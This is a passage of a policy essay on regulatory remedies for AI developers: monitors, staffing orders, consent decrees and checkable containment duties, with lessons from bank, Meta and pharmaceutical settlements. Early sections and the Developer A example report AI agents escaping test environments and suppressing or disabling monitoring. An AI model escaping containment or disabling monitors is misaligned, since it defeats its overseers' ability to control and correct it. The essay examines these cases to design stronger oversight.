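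OpenAI has admitted the break-in, and in October it reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The state still has to prove its more serious accusations. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. In its complaint, the state attributes this to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

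California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that this was why the full extent of the problem remained unknown (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the quarterly meetings and the promise of timely information in clause 18 did not give the state what it needed. A monitor with a right to read the incident logs would not have had to wait for OpenAI's answers.

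OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Similar incidents at other labs may help OpenAI argue that the problem is technically hard, but they are a weaker answer to the claim that it misled people about its own precautions.

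Bonta said at a press conference covered in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and make its testing safe. The state also wants restitution, civil penalties and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. None of the press accounts of these demands mentions a monitor, though that doesn't rule one out. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver to take charge of property. A monitor would be a milder step, so the court probably has the power to appoint one.

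The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The two named defendants would pay $400,000 between them if the court counted only the 80 losses of control that OpenAI is said to have reported, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The lower figure would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction may matter more than the penalty.

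No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported. Bonta repeated them in his weekly newsletter on November 22, according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, which reported no new ruling or settlement.

### What other states want from AI companies

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in what its attorney general called the first such suit by a state. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida seeks an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

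Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an individual. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. By Arlen and Kahan's reasoning, his personal liability could matter more than the size of the penalty, but Florida would first have to prove it.

In October a bipartisan group of eight states filed their own suits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over harm to minors.

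Most of these cases concern what chatbots tell their users. Even if the states win, a judge will fit the remedy to that harm, and an order about teenagers' conversations wouldn't necessarily cover the testing of agents. So many separate cases could also leave a company under several orders with different definitions and reporting dates. A joint settlement, like the one Meta reached with a group of states, would avoid that.

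### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC can order a company to stop, and its consent orders can add duties beyond the ban itself, such as the outside assessments in its privacy orders. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the act also broke a specific rule. Once an order is in place, each violation of it can cost the company more than $50,000.

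The FTC's easiest case against an AI developer would probably be over a false promise. If Developer A advertised that its agents could not leave their test environment, the six escapes would be good evidence of deception. If it had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show a likely injury to consumers, which is harder when the agents have reached only another company's servers.

The FTC can withdraw its own orders. In 2024 it accepted a consent order from Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The order barred Rytr from selling any review-generating service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The Trump administration had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to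 review earlier FTC orders for such burdens.

One weakness in the case against Rytr was that the complaint relied on what customers might do with the tool. An order based on a documented break-in would be harder to dismiss on that ground. Still, a company that expects friendlier commissioners in a few years has some reason to do the minimum until they arrive. A court decree is more durable because the authority needs a judge's approval to end it early.

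### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers closer to a bank regulator's. They cover general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission has been able to use them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators' access may extend to source code. If an evaluation raises a serious concern about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

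The Act has a procedure that resembles a consent order. Before demanding such measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that would deal with the systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. The Act doesn't mention monitors or safety staff here, but a company could presumably offer either.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Losing access to the European market could cost more, so the threat of losing it is the nearest equivalent to the threat of a bank losing its deposit insurance.

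The powers apply less clearly when a model escapes during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an experimental model's escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company was already selling a version of the same model in Europe.

### Audit laws, a federal bill and a voluntary accord

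California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law as enacted does not require independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028.

A law that makes companies keep their promises can lead them to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which covers models that OpenAI uses internally and provides for a halt to development at critical levels of danger. The newer framework mostly covers models released to outsiders and has no such halt. Both remain in effect, but SB 53 attaches penalties to the newer one. An authority that negotiates a consent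 order can avoid this problem by writing the duties itself.

Proposals before Congress for independent audits and outside evaluators, such as the FRONTIER Act, are closer to the industry-wide duties that Arlen and Kahan prefer, but none of them gives any authority power over a developer until it passes.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no authority can use it to impose a monitor or to fine a signatory that misses the year-end deadline for hiring an external auditor. A signatory that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could still face a deception claim from the FTC or a state.

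Developer A's regulator would therefore have to choose a legal basis that fits what the company has done. A false public promise would support a deception case, while the EU's powers would depend on what Developer A sells in Europe. If the company has made no public promises and sold nothing in Europe, an American state might have to rely on nuisance law, and would probably need to show a danger to the wider community.

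| Route | Trigger | Power to impose a monitor or staff | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bank regulator, for comparison | Unsafe practice or legal violation, past or imminent | Can order qualified staff; catch-all clause probably covers a monitor | Fines, removal of officials, loss of deposit insurance |
| California's supervision of charities | A charity's restructuring | Only what the charity accepts; OpenAI's memorandum includes neither | None stated in the memorandum; disputes go to court |
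| California's suit | Unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practice, or public nuisance | Court could probably appoint a monitor by injunction | $2,500 per violation per defendant, plus restitution and profits |
| Florida's suit | Deceptive practice, negligence or public nuisance, among others | Depends on the injunction | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practice | Outside assessors and other duties, usually by consent | More than $50,000 per violation of an existing order |
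| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk | Can appoint expert evaluators and make a company's commitments binding | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| State transparency and audit laws | Developing frontier models; no misconduct needed | No monitor under SB 53; annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
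| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Being a leading lab | Would place outside evaluators in labs | None unless enacted |
| White House accord | Voluntary signature | None; signatories agree to hire external auditors | None |

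## Writing duties that can be checked

These orders mostly impose three kinds of duty. A process duty requires the company to follow a procedure, such as reviewing each product for risks before release. A resource duty requires it to supply something, such as money, equipment or staff. A result duty requires it to achieve an outcome, such as keeping accidents below a limit, and usually lets the company choose the method.

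| | What an inspector can easily check | How a company can comply without changing its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Whether the procedure exists, who signed each step and when | Staff complete the steps, but nobody uses the answers to decide anything |
| Resource | Payrolls, invoices and equipment records | It relabels what it already spends, or makes little use of what it adds |
| Result | Whether the reported figure meets the target | It changes what it counts, looks less hard, or shifts the harm to where the figure doesn't reach |

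Result duties are closest to what the authority wants. But the two sides must first agree on a measure, and the company usually produces the figures. Process duties are easier to negotiate, partly because a company can promise to follow a procedure before anyone knows whether it will work. Developer A's procedure, training and log are process duties, as are most of the terms in OpenAI's memorandum with California.

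### The Wells Fargo order

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, largely to meet sales targets. Two regulators reached consent orders with the bank over its sales practices in September 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018) issued its own order, citing "widespread consumer abuses", and announced that four directors would leave by the end of the year.

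The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) blames a strategy that emphasized sales and growth without adequate risk management. It works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, the board submits a plan to improve its own oversight. The plan must cover how directors will hold senior managers accountable, give the risk staff enough independence and expertise, and tie pay to risk objectives.
2. By the same deadline, the company submits a plan for managing compliance and operational risks. This includes testing whether each business line follows the law, and reviewing how the company compensates customers it has harmed.
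3. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco decides whether the plans are acceptable. The company adopts them within 10 days of approval and cannot amend them without written permission.
4. The board reports on progress every quarter.
5. Outside experts acceptable to the Reserve Bank review the changes by September 30, 2018. After the changes have become part of ordinary operations, a second review assesses whether they work and are likely to last.

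The order also barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the Reserve Bank had accepted both plans and the first review.

Nearly all of the reforms are process duties, with some resource duties inside the plans. The order repeatedly calls for "effective" programs but doesn't define the word, and it sets no limit on unauthorized accounts or on harm to customers. The Reserve Bank decides what counts as effective. That is reasonable for a regulator whose examiners already know the bank, and it avoids writing a risk-management manual into the order. A state attorney general with no engineers would find it much harder to judge whether an AI developer's containment plan was acceptable, and might approve whatever the company's consultants had written.

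The second review is the best safeguard against compliance that exists only on paper. A company can easily write a plan and a progress report, but it has to run the new system for a while before anyone can judge whether it lasts.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a comprehensive privacy program. Every two years for 20 years, an independent professional had to assess the program and certify that its controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

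Facebook designed the controls, so the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, was judging whether they worked as Facebook described. The firm relied heavily on documents and statements from Facebook's managers. It also tested controls, but mainly those that Facebook had identified.

A researcher used a personality quiz to collect data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends, then passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the transfer affected as many as 87 million people. A newspaper reported on it in December 2015, but the scale became public only in March 2018. Between those dates, PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively.

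Most of the collection had happened before that period began, so the assessment may have been defensible given its scope. But Facebook had known about the transfer for more than a year when the period ended. An assessor told to find out where users' data had gone, and to check with outside app developers, would have had a much better chance of noticing the problem.

In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook and a new order, which took effect in April 2020. The FTC accused the company of breaking the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data and by failing to screen outside apps properly. Under the new order, assessors could no longer rely primarily on managers' assertions and had to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves. The order also created a privacy committee of independent directors and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief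 executive, to certify compliance personally. He could face penalties for a false certification, which is the kind of individual responsibility Arlen and Kahan recommend.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Rohit Chopra, objected that it didn't change the financial incentives behind the violations, since Facebook could still collect as much data as before. The new assessor was at least more critical than the old one. When the FTC proposed stricter terms in 2023, it said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. This suggests that the new rule on evidence made the assessments more candid, though candid assessments don't ensure that problems get fixed.

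The second order still consists mostly of process duties. Meta (formerly Facebook) must assess the risks of each new or modified product that uses people's data, document its safeguards and keep the records. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalize advertising. In their *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), the Center for Digital Democracy and 35 other organizations asked the FTC to confirm publicly whether it had reviewed Meta's risk assessment. The letter doesn't show that Meta skipped the assessment, but outsiders couldn't judge its quality, and Meta could complete a careful assessment and still go ahead with the advertising.

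### Meta's housing advertisements

Another settlement with Meta set numerical limits. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing advertisements. Even when a landlord chose a neutral audience, Meta's algorithms decided who in that audience saw the ad, and the department alleged that they relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to make delivery more even. Meta also paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty then available, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

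The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all ad views in that audience and its share of the housing ad's views. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

Suppose the eligible audience for an ad is 60 percent white, 20 percent Black, 15 percent Hispanic and 5 percent other, and the delivered shares are 70, 14, 11 and 5 percent. The differences are 10, 6, 4 and 0 points, which add up to 20, and the variance is half of that, or 10 percent. The ad would just pass the looser of the settlement's two limits, even though Black users' share of the views is 30 percent smaller than their share of the eligible audience.

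The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023) sets rising targets for the share of ads that had to stay within each variance limit. For race, 72.2 percent of the larger ads had to have a variance of 10 percent or less by April 2023, 76.1 percent by August and 81 percent by December. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures every four months. The results below, for ads with more than 1,000 views, come from the March and October editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

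| Limit on variance | Final target (share of ads) | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages and they matched Meta's, but it worked from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match mainly confirms the arithmetic. Guidehouse also built an artificial data set to test how Meta sampled users and estimated their race from surnames and locations. While following up on those tests, Meta discovered that a fault had made some of its samples too small. In the last five weeks of 2023, about one sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Because the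 targets were numerical, Guidehouse could calculate whether the fault affected the verdict, which no assessor could have done for a requirement of "reasonable assurance". It found that the fault could not have changed the verdict, because Meta had beaten each target by more than the possible error.

The best independent evidence comes from Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 percent for every ad without the system and below 10 percent for every ad with it. They had to estimate Meta's baseline from the ads that used the system, which probably makes the variance for those ads look lower than it was, but the results are still good evidence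 that the system changed who saw the ads.

Imana and colleagues also found several ways to meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance to see a housing ad:

- The settlement counts views, not people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by sex, if the eligible shares are equal.
- Every ad above the minimum size counts equally. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, they calculated that a company could leave out the largest 19 percent, as the 81 percent target permits, and thereby exempt 79 percent of all views. They didn't find that Meta had done this.
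- A company can even out delivery by showing the ad to fewer people in the favored group, without reaching anyone new in the other.

The last of these happened in some of their experiments. On average, ads that used the system reached about 10 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per person reached. The target could have been met without these losses. When the researchers divided an ad's budget among demographic groups instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

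Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without binding targets. The researchers tested this with an ad for a hair product. When they labeled it as a housing ad, about 43 to 44 percent of the users who saw it were Black. When they labeled the same ad as a job or credit offer, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the system. This was only one ad, shown to three different audiences, but it suggests that the binding target, though flawed, made more difference than the technology or a voluntary promise.

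### One containment duty, drafted three ways

Suppose Developer A ran 60,000 tests of its agents last year and had six escapes, or one in every 10,000 tests. Its regulator wants to impose a duty that will keep the agents contained.

A process duty could read, "Before each test, an engineer from outside the testing team reviews the test environment against a containment checklist and signs it." The monitor can easily compare the number of signatures with the number of tests. But if Developer A assigns four engineers to this, each must review about 65 environments per working day, or one every seven minutes. They can confirm that direct internet connections are blocked, but they won't have time to check whether an agent could get out through a shared service that has its own connection. The company could have a signed checklist for every test and still have another six escapes.

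A resource duty could read, "Developer A devotes at least 5 percent of its agent-testing computing power to attacks on its own test environments." The monitor can verify this from usage records. But the company could meet this duty by repeating attacks that its environments already block, and learn nothing. An order to hire more safety staff has a similar weakness if managers ignore what the new staff find.

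A **result duty** could read, "Developer A has no more than one escape per 20,000 tests in any year." This would halve the rate, but the company could comply by adding 60,000 trivial tests in which agents sort spreadsheets, giving it six escapes in 120,000 tests, exactly the permitted rate. It could also record a breakout by 50 agents as a single escape, or stop collecting the network logs that reveal escapes.

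A flat limit of three escapes a year would stop Developer A from padding the number of tests. But a company that still averaged six escapes a year would meet the limit by chance in about one year in seven. The limit would also give Developer A a stronger reason not to look for escapes.

The regulator would probably do better to combine the three:

> Developer A may not test an agent on hacking tasks unless, within the past 30 days, the same type of environment has withstood attacks that the monitor chose and Developer A's engineers had not seen. Developer A must supply its most capable model for these attacks, with safeguards reduced to the same level as in the planned test. If an agent escapes during any test, Developer A must stop tests of that type until the monitor confirms that Developer A has closed the escape route.

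Under this version, the company gains nothing by padding the number of tests or repeating old attacks. If the engineers don't yet know how to contain the agents, the duty stops the dangerous tests until they do. The duty still gives the company a reason to hide escapes, so the monitor should receive the network logs directly. The regulator could also ban false statements about containment. The National Law Review points out that a similar ban in Meta's 2026 settlement with the states lets attorneys general act on a misleading safety claim without proving a separate violation of consumer law.

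Even the combined duty can fail, because passing shows only that the monitor's attacks didn't work. During a real test, an agent may find a route the monitor never thought of.

### Keeping a technical duty current

The routes out of a test environment change with each model. OpenAI's agents, for instance, got out in July 2026 through weaknesses in shared infrastructure. An order that listed every route known when it was signed could be out of date within months, as soon as Developer A had a more capable model to test. Developer A would then have a legal duty to block the old routes but no duty to look for new ones.

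A duty can also become too easy to meet. Meta's final targets for housing ads took effect at the end of 2023 and stayed the same until the settlement's end date in June 2026. By the summer of 2024, Meta was beating the stricter target for race by almost eight percentage points, so it could have let delivery get noticeably worse without breaking the agreement. The two sides could ask the court to change the terms only if both agreed.

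The orders against Wells Fargo and Meta both allow for change. The Federal Reserve kept most of the detail in plans, which Wells Fargo could revise with the Reserve Bank's approval, and it reserved the right to order further reviews and impose additional restrictions. The Justice Department signed its settlement with Meta before the two sides had agreed on any targets. If they had not agreed by the end of 2022, with a short extension from the court, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its lawsuit. The deadline gave Meta a reason to negotiate seriously and gave both sides six months to find out what the technology could do.

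Under Meta's 2026 settlement with the states, teenagers start with a default limit of two hours a day, which automatically drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, NPR reports. The law firm Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) adds that the auditor will review Meta's plans for correcting any serious gaps in compliance. An automatic trigger avoids a new negotiation, but the parties have to predict what will need changing, which is difficult for the behavior of future AI models.

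Adding stricter terms to an order is much harder when the order has no agreed procedure for doing so. The FTC's proposed 2023 changes to the Facebook order would have barred Meta from profiting from minors' data in most circumstances, but the FTC had paused the proceedings by October 2025, according to the 36 organizations. Meta also disputes the agency's authority. Its lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only the judge's court has jurisdiction over the privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

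The main text of Developer A's order could therefore state the aim of keeping agents contained, and an annex could set out the technical requirements. The monitor would propose changes to the annex every three months, before the company tests a substantially more capable model, and after any escape by a new route. Developer A would have 14 days to object, and then the regulator would decide. The existing requirements would stay in force until that decision, and only the regulator could relax them.

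Developer A's lawyers would reasonably worry that a regulator could use the annex to impose duties the company would never have accepted. A judge may also hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that had only just changed. The order could address both problems by restricting the annex to containment, giving the company reasonable time to comply with each change, and letting it appeal to a court. But the company should not be allowed to continue a dangerous test while it appeals.

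## Ordering a company to hire safety staff

Under the checklist duty in the last example, Developer A's four reviewers had about seven minutes for each test environment. An authority can order the company to hire more reviewers, but a larger safety team does little good if it lacks the computing power to run its own tests, or if managers can overrule it without giving a reason. The authority can therefore order several things besides hiring.

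| What the authority orders | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A named officer | Somebody answers for each failure, and the regulator knows whom to call | The officer may take the blame for decisions that others made |
| A headcount or ratio | An inspector can count people, and managers can't quietly cut the team in a bad year | The company can relabel existing employees, and a count doesn't measure skill |
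| A budget or share of computing power | Safety staff can run serious experiments, and usage records show whether they did | The company may choose a convenient base for the percentage, or waste the money |
| A reporting line to the board or chief executive | Bad news bypasses managers whose pay depends on a release | Directors are part-time and may not understand what they hear |
| Power to stop work | Staff can act before anyone gets hurt | They may hesitate to use it against their employer, or use it on harmless work |
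| Protection from dismissal | Staff can be frank at less risk to their careers | The company may be stuck with a poor officer, and can still ignore a good one |

Headcount, money and computing power determine how much work safety staff can do, but whether managers can ignore them depends on whom they report to, whether they can stop work and whether they are protected from dismissal. OpenAI's memorandum with California gives the power to halt a release to the directors on its Safety and Security Committee rather than to employees.

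### Putting someone in charge

The best evidence on whether it helps to make somebody responsible for a goal comes from American employers' efforts to bring more women and Black people into management. Some employers hired full-time diversity staff or set up a committee, while others trained managers to recognize their biases or graded them on diversity. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, asked 708 private workplaces when they had adopted each measure. They matched the answers to the workplaces' annual federal workforce reports from 1971 to 2002 and looked at how each workplace changed after adopting a measure.

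The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | Not significant | −7% | Not significant |
| Grading managers on diversity | +6% | Not significant | −8% |

The gains were modest. In the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, white women's share of management rose from 15.7 to 17.1 percent, and Black women's from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Diversity training seemed to work better when someone was responsible for results. Among federal contractors, which had to assign a person to oversee affirmative action, training was followed by more white women and Black men in management.

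Employers chose these measures themselves, so the ones that hired diversity staff may have cared more about diversity. Kalev and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed only workplaces that adopted a given measure at some point. This weakens that explanation, but it can't rule out that an employer became more committed in the same year it appointed the staff.

Federal contractors are the closest thing in the data to companies under a staffing order, and the appointments achieved less there. Going by the published coefficients, full-time staff raised the odds by 23 percent for Black women and 27 percent for Black men at workplaces without federal contracts, but by only 8 and 10 percent at contractors. For white women, the increase was larger at contractors, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps somebody at the contractors was already doing part of the job, or perhaps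 employers that appoint staff by choice support them more than employers that have to appoint them.

For AI safety, the findings are a reason to put a named person in charge before paying for training, which Developer A's first order also required. They are much weaker evidence about how large a safety team should be. A diversity manager who wants to change who gets promoted can start with familiar recruitment methods, whereas a safety officer may have no known method for containing an AI agent.

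### What nurse ratios did for patients

Hospitals offer a direct test of whether requiring more staff improves safety. A California law that took effect in 2004 limits each nurse on a general medical or surgical ward to five patients. *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) followed 294 hospitals from before the law to after it. It measured how often patients who developed a serious complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, died of it, because alert nurses should catch these complications early.

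| Patients per nurse in 2000–2002 | Hospitals | Patients per nurse, 2000–2002 and 2005–2006 | Deaths after complications, same periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06, then 4.71 | 17.7%, then 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43, then 4.27 | 17.1%, then 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57, then 3.90 | 16.8%, then 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44, then 3.45 | 16.0%, then 12.7% |

The law clearly increased the number of nurses on the wards. But deaths fell everywhere, and they fell least in the hospitals that had added the most nurses. Cook and colleagues used each hospital's distance from the required ratio in 2000 to isolate the hiring that the law had probably caused. They found no significant effect on deaths, but the estimate was imprecise, so a small benefit remains possible.

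Nursing unions had predicted that the law might fail because the state could demand a plan of correction from a hospital that broke the ratio, but could not fine it. They also warned that hospitals could pay for the nurses by dismissing other staff, then give the nurses those people's work. Cook and colleagues couldn't check whether hospitals had done this. They also suggest that extra nurses may help only alongside other things, such as good equipment or management.

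Queensland, Australia, had a better result. In 2016 it required 27 public hospitals to average one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others not covered by the rule. Two years later, a patient's odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11 percent in the hospitals with the ratio. In the others they had risen by 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent lower odds of death. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses.

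The Queensland evidence has weak points too. The researchers measured staffing by surveying nurses, and only 32 percent answered before the change and 27 percent after it (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021, *RN4CAST Australia*). Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. The comparison of death rates is still hard to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the survey.

Together, the studies suggest that a headcount rule can save lives when lack of time causes the harm and the new staff already know what to do. Before Queensland's rule, nearly one in three nurses said they had too few colleagues to spot early signs that a patient was getting worse. Who is hired also matters. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study of 138,133 patients, linked more time from registered nurses to fewer deaths, but unusually high numbers of nursing assistants to more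 deaths.

Developer A's reviewers are similarly short of time. If it employed 16 of them instead of four, each would have almost half an hour per environment and might notice a shared service with its own internet connection. The extra time wouldn't help if nobody yet knew how to close that route to the internet.

More staff may also record more incidents. In California, recorded bedsores rose in the best-staffed hospitals, and Cook and colleagues dropped the measure because they suspected the rise came from attentive nurses diagnosing more of them.

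### Pfizer's compliance officers

A drug maker that settles fraud allegations in the United States often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The company accepts compliance duties, usually for five years, and in return the inspector general agrees not to bar it from federal health programs such as Medicare. Being barred would be nearly as serious for a drug maker as losing deposit insurance would be for a bank.

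Pfizer signed such an agreement in 2004 after Warner-Lambert, a company it had bought, promoted an epilepsy drug for unapproved uses. The settlement cost more than $430 million. *Big Penalties for Big Pharma*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that Pfizer promised compliance systems that would prevent a repeat.

Five years later Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, mostly over its painkiller Bextra. The total included $1 billion to settle civil claims that Pfizer had illegally promoted four drugs and paid kickbacks to health care providers, according to HHS (2009). It was the company's fourth marketing settlement in a decade. Federal prosecutor Mike Loucks said Pfizer had been marketing these drugs illegally while negotiating a settlement of the same charges in the earlier case, PsychiatryOnline reported.

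Pfizer did not lack a compliance officer. When it settled in 2009, Pfizer pointed out that its existing program already had a dedicated one. One of the four drugs, Lyrica, went on sale only in 2005, so any illegal promotion of it happened under the 2004 agreement. (Pfizer denied the civil allegations, except that it acknowledged some improper promotion of another of the drugs, Zyvox.)

The new agreement moved the compliance officer out of the general counsel's side of the business and required the officer to report to the chief executive, to remove conflicts of interest, according to CBS News' *Pfizer's Lawyers Play Musical Chairs in Wake of Bextra Settlement*. A general counsel has to defend the company against accusations, which is hard to combine with looking for new ones. The chief executive is responsible for sales and so has conflicts as well.

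Pfizer signed another agreement in 2018, over claims that it had used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2018) again requires a compliance officer who belongs to senior management and reports directly to the chief executive. The alleged misconduct was of a different kind this time, so the reporting line may have helped prevent illegal marketing. It's hard to be sure, because settlements often come years after the conduct. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer paying out millions, again, to settle off-label promotion charges* describes the roughly $98 million that Pfizer later paid over illegal promotion, but because of this delay, the payment doesn't show whether its sales staff behaved better after 2009.

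### TD Bank's hiring

TD Bank's problem was more clearly a lack of resources. In October 2024 the Canadian bank's American arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper program against money laundering. The penalties came to about $3 billion. The Justice Department said executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the compliance budget was not supposed to grow even as the bank's profits and risks did. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automatic monitoring did not cover 92 percent of its transactions by volume.

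A staffing order suits that kind of failure because the managers knew how to monitor transactions but had declined to pay for it. By the time of the pleas, TD said it had recruited more than 700 anti-money-laundering specialists. It later said it expected to spend about $500 million on fixing the failures in the 2025 financial year.

An order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, links staffing to dividends at TD's American banks. Before the banks pay a dividend, their boards must certify that they have committed enough money and staff to the fixes the order requires. The directors therefore have to vouch for the staffing level, and the parent company gets no dividend until they do. This also avoids setting a fixed number of staff, which might be wrong within a year. The condition would not affect a frontier developer that pays no dividends, but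 a regulator could require a similar certificate before each large training run.

The 700 hires show that TD spent money. The share of transactions it now monitors, and how quickly it reports suspicious ones, would be better evidence that the spending worked.

### The European compliance function

Two EU laws require large technology companies to have a compliance team, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The Digital Services Act applies this requirement to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies it to "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple and Google that control access to large digital markets.

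The two laws describe the team, which they call a compliance function, in almost the same words. It must be independent of the company's operations and have enough authority, resources and access to the top management body. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to that body, and the company can't remove the head without that body's approval. Under the Digital Services Act, the team also checks that the company has identified and taken measures against the serious risks its service creates, and it organizes the yearly outside audit.

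Neither law fixes the size of the team. This avoids an arbitrary number but leaves room to argue about what counts as "sufficient" resources. The protection from dismissal is also fairly weak. It stops a product manager from removing the head of compliance, but the board can still do so. An authority that wanted stronger protection could require the company to notify it and give reasons before any dismissal.

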